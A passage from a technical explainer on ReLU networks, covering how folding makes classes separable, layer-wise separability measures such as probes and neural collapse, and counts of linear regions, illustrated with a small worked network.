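So in the seven-layer solution, a corridor belonging to the inner class must cross the ring somewhere. This corridor causes errors only if data points fall inside it. A narrow network can therefore separate a finite sample perfectly even though it cannot separate the complete ring from the disc.

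### When each class must have a single region

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove a related limit. Each class has at most one decision region if a network meets three conditions:

- The first hidden layer is no wider than the input, and no later hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- The weight matrices of the hidden layers have full rank, meaning that no layer loses more dimensions than its width forces it to.
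- The activation function is continuous, always increasing, and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU qualifies, but ReLU does not.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer's activation space, the points assigned to a given class form an intersection of half-spaces, which is always connected (in one piece). Under the three conditions, undoing a layer keeps a connected set connected, so the inputs assigned to that class also form a connected set.

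The result can fail when its conditions aren't met. Nguyen and colleagues construct a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and full-rank weights in which one class has two regions. Class B also has two regions in the worked network, which breaks two conditions because it uses ReLU and its two second-layer neurons have identical weights.

The two regions of class B join if the worked network switches to leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 and b₂'s weight on a₂ changes from 1 to 1.01. The network then meets every condition of the theorem, which the switch to leaky ReLU alone does not achieve. The band of class A between the two regions ends in a point at (−485, 50), and class B joins beyond it. A plot of the area around the origin would still show class B in two pieces, so a two-dimensional plot can't confirm or refute the theorem unless it extends far enough.

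Nguyen and colleagues argue that the limit also matters for security. They rotated an image of the digit 1 in both directions, assigning rotations of up to 5 degrees to one class and rotations of 15 to 20 degrees to a second. A leaky ReLU network with 784 hidden neurons, one per pixel, made no errors on the training images. The second class's images form two separate groups, but the theorem implies that its region is connected. The researchers found a path between the groups, and the network assigned every image they sampled along it to the second class. The path passed through an adversarial example, a slightly altered image from the first class that the network misclassified. They recommend a layer wider than the input to avoid such paths, but they did not repeat the search on a wider network, so the experiment doesn't show that extra width would remove them.

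The rotated digits also show that, for separating data, a layer's width should be compared with the number of dimensions the data occupies. Rotation has one degree of freedom, so the images lie along a curve in a 784-dimensional space. A layer of 784 neurons leaves many unused dimensions in which to fold that curve, and the network separated the training images without difficulty. The two theorems compare width with the number of inputs because they concern the whole input space, including the vast areas that contain no data.

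### Looking for folds in a network trained on poker hands

To test whether training produces folds, Keup and Helias derived a prediction about individual neurons. If a neuron's crease exposes an inner class, that class should have pre-activations near zero. The surrounding classes should lie on both sides of the crease, with some pre-activations clearly negative and others clearly positive. A histogram of the neuron's pre-activations for a surrounding class should therefore have two peaks and a dip near zero. Neuron b₂ fits this description, with pre-activations between −0.5 and 0.5 for class A and below or above that range for class B.

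They tested the prediction on networks that classify poker hands. The input is ten numbers giving the suit and rank of each of five cards, and the ten classes range from nothing to a royal flush. The layers, including the input and output, have 10, 100, 100 and 10 units. A linear classifier does little better than chance on this task. After training on about a million hands, the network they examined most closely made no training errors on any class except the three kinds of flush.

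Many neurons in the trained networks had the predicted two-peaked responses, while those in untrained networks had a single peak close to a bell curve. Keup and Helias measured the difference with Hartigan's dip statistic, which increases as a distribution departs from a single peak. Cards take discrete values, so some histograms would have several peaks anyway. Stronger evidence is that the peak near the crease appeared for some classes but not others. The data also spread into many more directions after the ReLU than before it, as folding would require.

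None of the angles was close to zero, which rules out the slicing method as the main mechanism in these networks. But neurons with strong dips had about the same angles as neurons with weak ones, so the angle did not show which folds were useful. Keup and Helias suspect that the layers were too narrow for the difference to appear.

They then silenced groups of ten neurons in ten trained networks. They measured performance with the F1 score, averaged over the seven classes, which penalises both missed members of a class and false alarms. The intact networks scored 0.97 on average. Silencing ten neurons with strong dips lowered the score considerably, but silencing ten with weak dips had only a small effect.

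This is good evidence that the dip identifies neurons the network depends on, at least in groups of ten. It is weaker evidence that folding is the reason, because neurons with strong dips may also have larger output weights, for example, and the comparison did not hold those constant. It also doesn't show what each of the ten neurons contributed.

### Measuring folding along a straight line

Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, define a number for how much a network folds its input space. They draw a straight line between two inputs and list the activation patterns π₁, π₂, …, πₙ along it. The distance d between two patterns is the number of neurons that are on in one and off in the other. The folding measure is

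χ = 1 − (largest d(πᵢ, π₁)) / (sum of all d(πᵢ, πᵢ₊₁))

The denominator counts every switch along the line, and the numerator is the greatest distance from the starting pattern. If no neuron switches more than once, the two are equal and χ is 0, but χ approaches 1 if neurons keep switching back and forth.

In the worked network, the line from (3, −4) to (−4, 3) passes through seven activation regions:

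| x₁ along the line | On/off states of a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 0 to −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| −1 to −2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 4 |
| −2 to −3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| −3 to −4 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |

There are six switches and the largest distance is 4, so χ = 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. With only the first layer's neurons, χ would be 0, because a straight line can cross a flat boundary only once. The measure can therefore be above 0 only with at least two hidden layers.

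χ detects neurons returning to an earlier state along a line. Lewandowski and colleagues present it as a way to quantify the folding that Keup and Helias describe, but the two are different. The three-neuron network separates the disc from the ring by folding, yet χ is 0 on every line because the network has only one hidden layer. In the worked network, the line from (−1, −2) to (3, 3) goes from class B through class A and back into class B. It crosses the crease that makes the classes separable, but each neuron switches on once, so χ is again 0. A low χ therefore doesn't mean that a network separates the classes without folding.

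Lewandowski and colleagues measured χ in networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each network had 60 hidden neurons, arranged in layers ranging from two of 30 to ten of 6. Typical folding values, computed only from lines that showed some folding, rose with depth. The correlation was 0.987, but it was calculated from a single random seed, the one whose networks trained best. Networks that trained poorly folded less, which the researchers take as a hint that folding helps a network generalise to new images. The ten-layer networks fit this idea poorly, since they reached only about 85% validation accuracy, compared with more than 95% for networks with up to five layers.

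Larger networks folded along more lines, but the folding was not stronger. The share of lines with any folding rose from 35% with two layers of 30 neurons to 97% with two layers of 300. Some increase is to be expected, because a single neuron that switches twice makes χ positive, and a larger network has more neurons that could do so.

A follow-up, *Exploiting Space Folding by Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Pisoni and colleagues, 2026), shows that χ can change when a path is followed in reverse. For example, the patterns 000, 111 and 001 give 0.4 in that order and 0.6 in reverse. The researchers also tracked folding while a network with two layers of 256 neurons learned CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The median folding value was lowest before training and rose along with validation accuracy. In well-trained networks, it was higher on lines between images of the same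 class than on lines between images of different classes. The researchers conjecture that accurate classification requires folding each class into a more compact shape. The rise during training only weakly supports this, because many properties of a network change steadily as it learns, and the researchers did not vary the amount of folding to test its effect on accuracy.

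## Measuring how separable the classes are at each layer

Folding explains how a network can make classes linearly separable by its last hidden layer, but not whether separability increases gradually across the layers or mostly in a few of them. Several groups have measured separation at each layer, and their results depend partly on what they measured.

### Linear probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed attaching a linear probe to every layer of a network. Each probe computes class probabilities, softmax(Wh + b), from the layer's activations h, and training it never changes the network. The training problem is convex, so the probe can't get stuck in a poor solution when a better one exists.

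They applied this to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks that had already learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel (the outputs of one filter across the image) into a single number. The error on validation images fell as follows:

| Position | Numbers available to the probe | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
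| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 87% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

Block 8 is the only one where the error rose. Later probes had more inputs, which could explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. The error barely changed at blocks 4 and 8, where the number of inputs doubled, and it fell steadily between them. Alain and Bengio found similarly smooth progress in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, and in a small network for MNIST digits. They regard this progress as a by-product of training, which only rewards separability at the last layer.

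Later layers can't contain more information about the image than earlier ones, so a probe's score reflects how conveniently the information is arranged. In the worked example, a probe can separate the classes in the second layer but not in the first, even though the second layer keeps at most the value of t.

### Information the network doesn't use

The main objection to probes is that they show what can be read from a layer, which may differ from what the network uses. In the first layer of the worked network, for example, a probe can recover which arm of class A's band an input lies on from the sign of a₁ − a₂. But the second layer receives only the sum a₁ + a₂, so the difference has no effect on any prediction.

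One control is to erase the information and see whether the output changes. We can do this here by replacing a₁ and a₂ with their average. For the input (2, −3), the outputs 2 and 0 become 1 and 1. The probe can no longer separate the arms, but t is still 2 and the score is still 0.5, so the network was not using the difference between a₁ and a₂. In a large network, it is much harder to erase one piece of information without damaging others.

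A probe can also succeed through its own flexibility. Levin gives Thomas Cover's formula for the number of ways a flat cut through the origin can divide N points in n dimensions between two classes, provided the points have no special alignment:

C(N, n) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (N − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to n − 1]

N examples can be split into two classes in 2^N ways. By the formula, a linear probe on 1,000 neurons can fit all of these labellings when there are 1,000 examples, and exactly half of them when there are 2,000. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore uninformative if the layer is wide enough, because the probe could have fitted random labels equally well. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on shuffled labels, and by scoring the original probe only on new examples.

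A probe can perform well on new examples even if training the network didn't produce the separation. In Alain and Bengio's MNIST network, probe error on test images fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained. Random weights followed by ReLUs were enough to produce this drop, and the first ReLU reduced the error most. The same network before training is therefore a fair baseline.

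### A constant factor per layer

Probe accuracy stops rising once the classes are separable, even if later layers go on pulling them apart. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, used a measure that can keep changing. For each layer, they compute two matrices. SS_w is the average scatter of examples around the mean of their own class, and SS_b is the scatter of the class means around the overall mean. The "separation fuzziness" is

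D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and SS_b⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts SS_b only in the directions where the class means differ. With two classes, D is the variance within the classes along the line joining their means, divided by the variance between the means. A smaller D means the classes are tighter and better separated.

The worked network receives four inputs, all with x₂ = −1. Those with x₁ = 1.8 and 2.2 are in class A, and those with x₁ = 1 and 3 are in class B. Both classes have their mean at x₁ = 2, and their means also coincide in the first layer, so the variance between classes is zero and D is undefined at both stages. In the second layer, class A is at (0.8, 0) and (1.2, 0.2), and class B is at (0, 0) and (2, 1). The means are now (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.5), which differ along b₂. The variance along b₂ is 0.13 within the classes and 0.04 between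 them, so D = 0.13/0.04 = 3.25. At the output, both class A points score 0.3 and both class B points score −0.5, so the variance within the classes is zero and D is 0.

The classes were already perfectly separable in the second layer, where D was 3.25. D and probe accuracy can therefore give different answers about which layer separates the classes. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) scores the layers of language models by dividing the distance between class means by the spread within the classes. It similarly warns that two layers with the same score can differ in how well the best possible classifier would do.

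He and Su found that D shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each layer, so that D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0 after l layers. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, which halves D about every three and a half layers. If D started at 100, it would be 81.8 after one layer, 13.4 after ten and 2.2 after nineteen, so most of the absolute reduction happens in the first ten layers.

### Where the law holds

The clearest results come from small, fully connected ReLU networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers of 100 neurons. He and Su trained them for 600 epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images of clothing, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. At all three depths and with all three training methods, log D fell almost linearly with layer number, with correlations between −0.997 and −1.000. In a 20-layer network, this pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared by about epoch 100.

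The law also held in He and Su's modified versions of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG. In residual and densely connected networks, it appeared only when they measured whole blocks instead of single layers. It was less clear in ResNet18 and often unclear without batch normalisation. It did not appear in BERT, a transformer language model that they fine-tuned to classify sentences by sentiment.

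Two details of the experiments weaken the case for a general law. He and Su tried several learning rates and kept the network that fitted the law best, so the near-perfect correlations show what networks can do under favourable settings. The law also describes the training examples, and holds only roughly on test data. One network had a correlation of −0.997 and classified every training image correctly, but got only 23.85% of new CIFAR-10 photographs right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

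Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, tested when separation is even across layers. They measured separation with the logarithm of a simpler ratio, total within-class variance divided by total between-class variance, which includes scatter in every direction. For the four points above, that ratio is 16.25 in the second layer instead of 3.25. They varied the slope of leaky ReLU for negative inputs from 1, which makes the network linear, to 0, which is ordinary ReLU. They also varied the randomness of training by changing the learning rate, batch size, dropout (randomly silencing neurons during training) and noise in the data.

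Networks with strong nonlinearity and little randomness separated the classes mostly in their deeper layers, while those with weak nonlinearity and a lot of randomness did so mostly in their earlier ones. Each layer contributed equally to the separation only when the two were balanced, and Shi and colleagues write that "just as many networks" break the law as follow it. They reproduced the whole pattern with a mechanical model, a chain of blocks joined by springs, in which friction stands for nonlinearity and shaking stands for randomness.

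In the MNIST experiments, the networks with the most even separation had the highest test accuracy. More dropout also made separation more even in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy improved. But dropout can improve accuracy for other reasons, so this doesn't show that more even separation was the cause.

The explanation for the law is also unsettled. He and Su consider nonlinearity essential because linear steps leave D roughly unchanged. But the worked network's linear output layer reduced D from 3.25 to 0. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives a constant factor for networks with no nonlinearity, using the same simple ratio as Shi and colleagues. In this theory, L layers of N neurons multiply the ratio by about e^(−rL/N), where r depends on the data and the network. At large widths, doubling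 both depth and width leaves the total reduction unchanged.

The derivation assumes that examples within a class are interchangeable and that the classes are too. Real samples don't have this symmetry, and Gawade and colleagues say the law does not hold for them in general. When they trained linear networks on sampled data, the ratio fell more slowly than predicted in the first layers and then by the predicted factor in later ones. Linear layers can't make linearly inseparable classes separable, so these results also show that the ratio can fall steadily without any gain in linear separability.

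### Early separation and late compression

Probes often give a less even picture. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, argue that large image classifiers split into two parts. The early layers, the "extractor", make the classes linearly separable, and the later layers, the "tunnel", mainly compress the result. They place the start of the tunnel at the first layer where a probe reaches 95% (or 98%) of the network's final accuracy:

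| Network | Training data | Layer at 95% | Layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

The split between extractor and tunnel is clear in VGG-19 but depends heavily on the threshold in ResNet-34. Making the fully connected networks deeper lengthened only the tunnel, and the extractor still ended at about the fourth layer. More classes made the tunnel shorter, which helps explain why ResNet-50's probe error kept falling to the last block, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes compared with ten in CIFAR-10.

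This account is compatible with a steady fall in D. In VGG-19's tunnel, each class's activations moved closer to their centre and the centres moved further apart, while probe accuracy barely changed. The activations came to vary appreciably in only about as many directions as there were classes.

When Masarczyk and colleagues reset VGG-19's tunnel layers to the weights they had before training, performance fell significantly, even though probes could already separate the classes before the tunnel began. The network's output layer takes input only from the last hidden layer, so it relies on the tunnel to pass on the information in the right form. Because a probe bypasses the tunnel, a flat probe curve doesn't mean that the trained network can do without those layers.

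Compression makes new classes harder to separate. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy was usually highest just before the tunnel and fell inside it. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general this is in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each new dataset, they divided the probe accuracy at the layer just before the output by the best accuracy at any layer. This ratio, averaged over the datasets, was below 80% for 39 networks, which the researchers call a strong tunnel. Thirteen networks had medium tunnels, eight weak ones and four practically none.

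More classes, higher image resolution and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies) all reduced the effect. With augmentation, the average share of accuracy kept rose from 64% to 78%. Among widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. Late compression is therefore common in networks trained on small images with few classes, but is not a general property of deep networks.

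### Neural collapse before the last layer

The extreme form of compression is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described for the last hidden layer. It appears when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on the training set. Four things happen together:

- Examples of a class converge on their class mean.
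- The class means become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and spread out at equal angles. With C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1), so ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.
- The output weights for each class line up with its mean.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) looked for the same changes in earlier layers of a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18, using five image datasets. Most layers showed some collapse, and deeper layers usually showed more. The spread within classes fell mainly in the earlier layers and then levelled off, but the angles between class means kept growing through the whole network. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean reproduced the network's predictions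 well before the last layer on MNIST, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100. Training also didn't significantly reduce the spread within CIFAR-100 classes. All of these measurements used training images, so they don't show whether the same patterns hold for new images.

Parker and colleagues measure spread as D divided by the number of classes, so the levelling off they found could directly contradict the law of data separation. It does so only if the spread also stopped shrinking by a constant factor at each layer, because a constant-factor decline flattens out in absolute terms too. Even the last layer rarely collapses completely, though its features are usually closer to collapse than those of earlier layers (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022, *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*).

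### Counting pieces and holes

Another approach measures whether the shape of each class becomes simpler from layer to layer, without using distances between class means. In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. They built three artificial datasets with known shapes: nine discs inside a larger disc with matching holes, nine pairs of interlocked rings, and nine sets of nested spheres. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained at least 30 networks until each network made no errors on the training data and almost none on new points.

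The number of pieces and holes fell from layer to layer, usually until each class formed a single piece without holes. ReLU networks simplified the data fastest and tanh networks slowest. Interlocked rings took the most layers to simplify. In shallower networks, most of the change happened in the last layers.

They also tested networks with ten layers of ten neurons on MNIST, separating the digit 0 from all other digits. The sum of the Betti numbers for the zeros, at the finest scale they used, was:

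| Activation | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 106 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 182 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
| Tanh | 525 | 408 | 356 | 233 | 156 | 9 |

These totals depend heavily on scale, because a finite set of images has loops or hollows only once someone chooses which images count as neighbours. Naitzat and colleagues linked each image to its nearest neighbours and counted the steps between images. With a looser limit on the number of steps, the total for the input was 6, and with the loosest limit it was 1. The fall from 525 is therefore a change in fine-grained structure, some of which may come from how the images happened to be sampled.

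Beshkov reproduced the rapid fall in the measured counts on the artificial datasets using fewer points. When he then calculated the topology from the regions that the network squashes or glues together, it changed much more gradually. The early layers may twist a class so that its holes still exist but become hard to detect in a sample. Retesting therefore supports the measured counts, but not the claim that early ReLU layers quickly change the topology itself.

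Separability doesn't require simpler topology either. In the second layer of the network from the worked example, the classes are already separable even though class B is still in two pieces.

### Tests on transformers

In language models, probe accuracy often peaks before the final layers, whereas Alain and Bengio saw it improve steadily with depth in image classifiers. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) measured probe accuracy across transformer layers on three datasets for classifying sentiment, news topics and question types. Accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers, but the activations lined up with the output vectors for the correct answers only in the final layers. This resembles the extractor and tunnel in one respect, since the classes become readable well before the model puts them in the form its output step needs.

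Specialised final layers can be a drawback in vision transformers too. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that probes on the last layers did worse when the new images differed from the pretraining data, while middle layers were more robust. The best place to probe within a layer depended on the size of this shift. It was just after the activation function of the feedforward part (the part of each layer that processes each position separately) when the shift was large, and at the layer normalisation before that part when the shift was very small. A single score per layer can therefore miss information that is easier to read elsewhere in the same layer.

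*StateSwap* (2026) combines this kind of measurement with an intervention. In two language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, it compares the hidden states produced when multiple-choice prompts are framed around supporting an answer with those produced when they are framed around eliminating one. The difference between the two sets of states, relative to their spread, was weak in the early layers, strongest in the middle and weaker again towards the end. The experiment then swaps states within the most separable layers, 11 to 20 in Qwen, to test whether the model's behaviour changes systematically. The swap is needed because separability alone doesn't show whether the model uses the difference.

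## How many linear regions depth creates and where training puts them

Linear regions are another way to compare layers, and they describe the network's function instead of the data. The decision boundary between two classes has at most one flat piece inside each linear region, so the number of regions limits how complicated the boundary can be.

### The most regions one layer can make

We can derive the limit of seven regions for three neurons in a plane by adding their lines one at a time. The first line makes two regions. The second line crosses the first, so it has two pieces, and each piece splits one region, which makes four. The third line crosses both earlier lines, so it has three pieces and adds three regions. In general, a layer of n neurons with d inputs makes at most

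C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n neurons. For three lines in a plane, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Zaslavsky. A layer in the plane reaches the maximum exactly when no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. If n is much larger than d, the sum is close to n^d/d!. If n is no larger than d, it is 2^n, and every on/off combination occurs.

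By this formula, four neurons in one layer can make 11 regions in the plane. The worked network has four neurons in two layers and makes only 10 activation regions, so depth doesn't automatically add regions. Depth can add them because a bent boundary can cross the same line several times, while two straight lines cross at most once.

### How composing layers multiplies regions

The tent map shows how large this advantage can be. It needs two neurons and one input:

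T(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2)

T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. A second copy takes T(x) as its input. That input covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 in the first half of x's range, and covers it again in reverse in the second half, so the graph of T(T(x)) has two tents side by side, made of four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 neurons and give 2^10 = 1,024 pieces. In a single layer with one input, 20 neurons have at most 20 switching points, so they make at most 21 pieces.

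*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) uses a version with an extra ReLU around each copy and derives the general rule that adding a function with p pieces to one with q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, but feeding one into the other can give pq. A network only adds the outputs of neurons in the same layer, but it feeds each layer's outputs into the next.

The extra pieces can produce extra class borders. According to *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), k composed copies of the tent map equal ½ at exactly 2^k points, so a cut-off of ½ gives the ten-layer network a decision boundary of 1,024 points. If 1,024 evenly spaced inputs alternate between two classes, the ten-layer network classifies all of them correctly. Telgarsky's counting argument shows that any function with 21 pieces misclassifies at least 314 of them.

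*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates a later version of the result, which covers the whole interval instead of a finite set of points. It uses functions made of many copies of the tent map, which need networks with a number of layers and neurons proportional to L². For large enough L, every ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L neurons differs from such a function by at least 1/32 on average.

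Montúfar and colleagues extend the idea to any number of inputs. They divide each layer's neurons into d equal groups, one for each input. A group of p neurons folds its input so that p neighbouring intervals land on the same interval. Whatever the later layers compute there then appears in all p places. This kind of folding lays parts of the input space on top of one another, unlike the one-to-one creases that Keup and Helias describe. With L layers of n neurons each, where n is at least d, the maximum number of linear regions is at least

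⌊n/d⌋^(d(L − 1)) × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)]

where ⌊n/d⌋ means n/d rounded down. For two inputs and five layers of four neurons, this gives 2^8 × 11 = 2,816 regions, compared with at most 211 for 20 neurons in one layer. For one input and ten layers of two neurons, it gives 1,536, so even the tent map doesn't reach the maximum. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) had already shown an advantage for deep networks, but only in the limit of very large networks. There is also a ceiling: N neurons can't make more than 2^N linear regions, however they are arranged.

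A network with many linear regions cannot necessarily shape each one freely. The tent network's 1,024 pieces alternate between just two slopes, 1,024 and −1,024, and it has too few weights to set each piece separately. The number of regions also depends on the values of the weights. If we halve every hidden neuron's weights and bias, each copy becomes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which peaks at ½. The next copy has its crease at ½, and its inputs never exceed that value. Ten layers then give only two pieces between 0 and 1.

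Montúfar and colleagues point out that small enough changes to any network's weights lose no regions. Randomly chosen weights therefore have a chance, though possibly a tiny one, of producing a very large number of regions.

### How many regions networks actually have

Berzal concludes from these results that depth is "fundamentally more powerful than width". But the results concern the best possible weights, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that they don't prove training will find those weights.

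Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network typically has. They consider a network with N neurons, d inputs and random weights and biases, where N is at least d. In any sufficiently large cube of the input space, the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)^d / d!

The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' pre-activations change with the input and on how tightly the random biases cluster. The number of layers does not appear separately. For the whole input space, a less formal argument gives about N^d/d! regions, which is roughly the maximum for N neurons in a single layer.

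With one input, a new region starts wherever some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. For one neuron to add many regions, its pre-activation must cross zero many times, which requires either very large swings or a bias at just the right level. The tent network has steep slopes and carefully placed creases, but random weights are unlikely to produce this combination. Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient-based training would also have difficulty finding it.

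Training could still break the bound, because T is not guaranteed to stay small as the weights change. To try to increase the number of regions, they trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points, a task on which extra regions should help. The informal estimate for 96 neurons is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, while the formula of Montúfar and colleagues shows that more than 34 million are possible. The count rose over 2,000 epochs, generally more when the network memorised more points, but it stayed within a small multiple of its starting value at every learning rate and initial weight scale they used.

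They also trained networks on MNIST and counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. Over 20 epochs, the count dipped slightly and then recovered.

Counts by Gaines and Bi allow an independent check. They trained networks with four inputs to separate three clusters of points, then enumerated every region. The table compares their averages with the two formulas for maximum counts:

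| Layers of 16 neurons | Regions after training | Maximum if all neurons were in one layer | Number known to be possible with these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 644,352 |
| 3 | about 223,000 | 213,053 | about 165 million |
| 4 | about 624,000 | 679,121 | about 42 billion |

The trained networks had close to the maximum number of regions that a single layer with the same number of neurons can make. Narrower networks had far fewer. For example, networks with four layers of four neurons averaged 448 regions, while a single layer of 16 neurons can make up to 2,517.

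The claim that networks have few regions is more limited for images. When a network has more inputs than neurons, Hanin and Rolnick's bound becomes 2^N, which is simply the total number of on/off patterns possible for N neurons. Their MNIST results count only the regions that a line or plane passes through, and a network could have vastly more in the full 784-dimensional space.

Networks with similar numbers of linear regions can also have different boundaries, since only neurons beyond the first layer have boundaries that bend. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help in practice more by making networks easier to train than by letting them represent more functions. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) instead restricts the weights so that successive layers compose triangular waves from the start. Its method is designed for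 one-dimensional convex functions.

### How the regions fit together

Gaines and Bi also proved that, for almost all weights, the regions of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, regardless of the network's width and depth. Two regions are neighbours if they share a face, which in the plane is an edge.

Their proof adds the neurons one at a time. Suppose a new neuron's boundary has p pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the number of regions grows by p. The pieces are also p new faces, and the new boundary adds one more face each time it crosses an old face and splits it. Two pieces of the new boundary meet at each crossing. The pieces have one dimension fewer than the regions, so the same theorem in that lower dimension limits the crossings to (d − 1)p. The number of faces therefore grows by at most dp when the number of regions grows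 by p. Since each face belongs to two regions, the average number of faces per region can't exceed 2d.

In the worked network, adding b₂ creates three regions and five faces. Three of the faces are pieces of b₂'s boundary, and the other two come from splits where that boundary bends. The complete network has ten regions and 14 faces, so each region has 2.8 neighbours on average, below the limit of 4. The average gets closer to the limit in larger networks. It was 7.85, against a limit of 8, in the four-input networks with four layers of 16 neurons.

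The other result limits how far apart regions can be. If the widest layer has m neurons, one can get from any region to any other in at most (m + 1)^depth crossings, where depth is the number of hidden layers, regardless of the number of inputs. A straight line between two regions crosses each first-layer boundary at most once, so those boundaries cut it into at most m + 1 segments. Within each segment, the line again crosses each second-layer boundary at most once, because those boundaries are flat there, so there are at most (m + 1)² segments after two layers. Each further layer multiplies the limit by m + 1.

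The limit is usually far above the actual distance. For four layers of 16 neurons it is 17^4 = 83,521, but Gaines and Bi estimated that the two most distant regions were only about 76 crossings apart with four inputs and 71 with five, although the five-input networks had about eight times as many regions. A detour can cross fewer boundaries than a straight line. In the worked network, the straight line from (3, −4) to (−4, 3) crosses six boundaries, but a detour through the upper right quadrant crosses two.

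Regions that contain training data tend to have more neighbours than other regions. Gaines and Bi found this in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and California house prices. The regions with data also tended to have more than 2d neighbours, which is the limit on the average over all regions. For the two image datasets, they examined only the last few layers, treating a hidden layer with 5 or 10 dimensions as the input space. For CIFAR-10 and the house prices, they stopped searching for regions at 8 million, then added any missed regions that contained sampled data.

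In the two image classifiers, regions with data were also more often unbounded. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may concentrate its complexity between the classes, where the decision boundary has to be, and leave the data in the outer regions, but they consider the cause unresolved.

### Regions move towards the decision boundary

A steady total can hide a lot of movement. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the density of regions around individual inputs during training. They usually estimate it as follows:

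1. Choose 25 random perpendicular directions and step a small distance r both ways along each, which gives 50 points around the input.
2. Pass the points through the network and, in each layer, count the neurons that are on for some points and off for others.
3. Add up the counts for all layers.

They call the total the local complexity. In the worked network, we can use the two axes as directions and set r = 0.2. Around (0.1, 0.9), the four points are (0.3, 0.9), (−0.1, 0.9), (0.1, 1.1) and (0.1, 0.7). Neuron a₁ is off only at the second point. The values of t are 1.2, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8, so b₁ is on at two points and off at two. No other neuron switches, so the local complexity is 2.

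The method counts boundaries rather than regions near an input, and it becomes less accurate as the layers distort the arrangement of points. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the distortion stayed low for r up to 0.014. Humayun and colleagues also compared the estimate with exact region counts around 500 MNIST training images at 20 stages of training, and the two followed the same trend.

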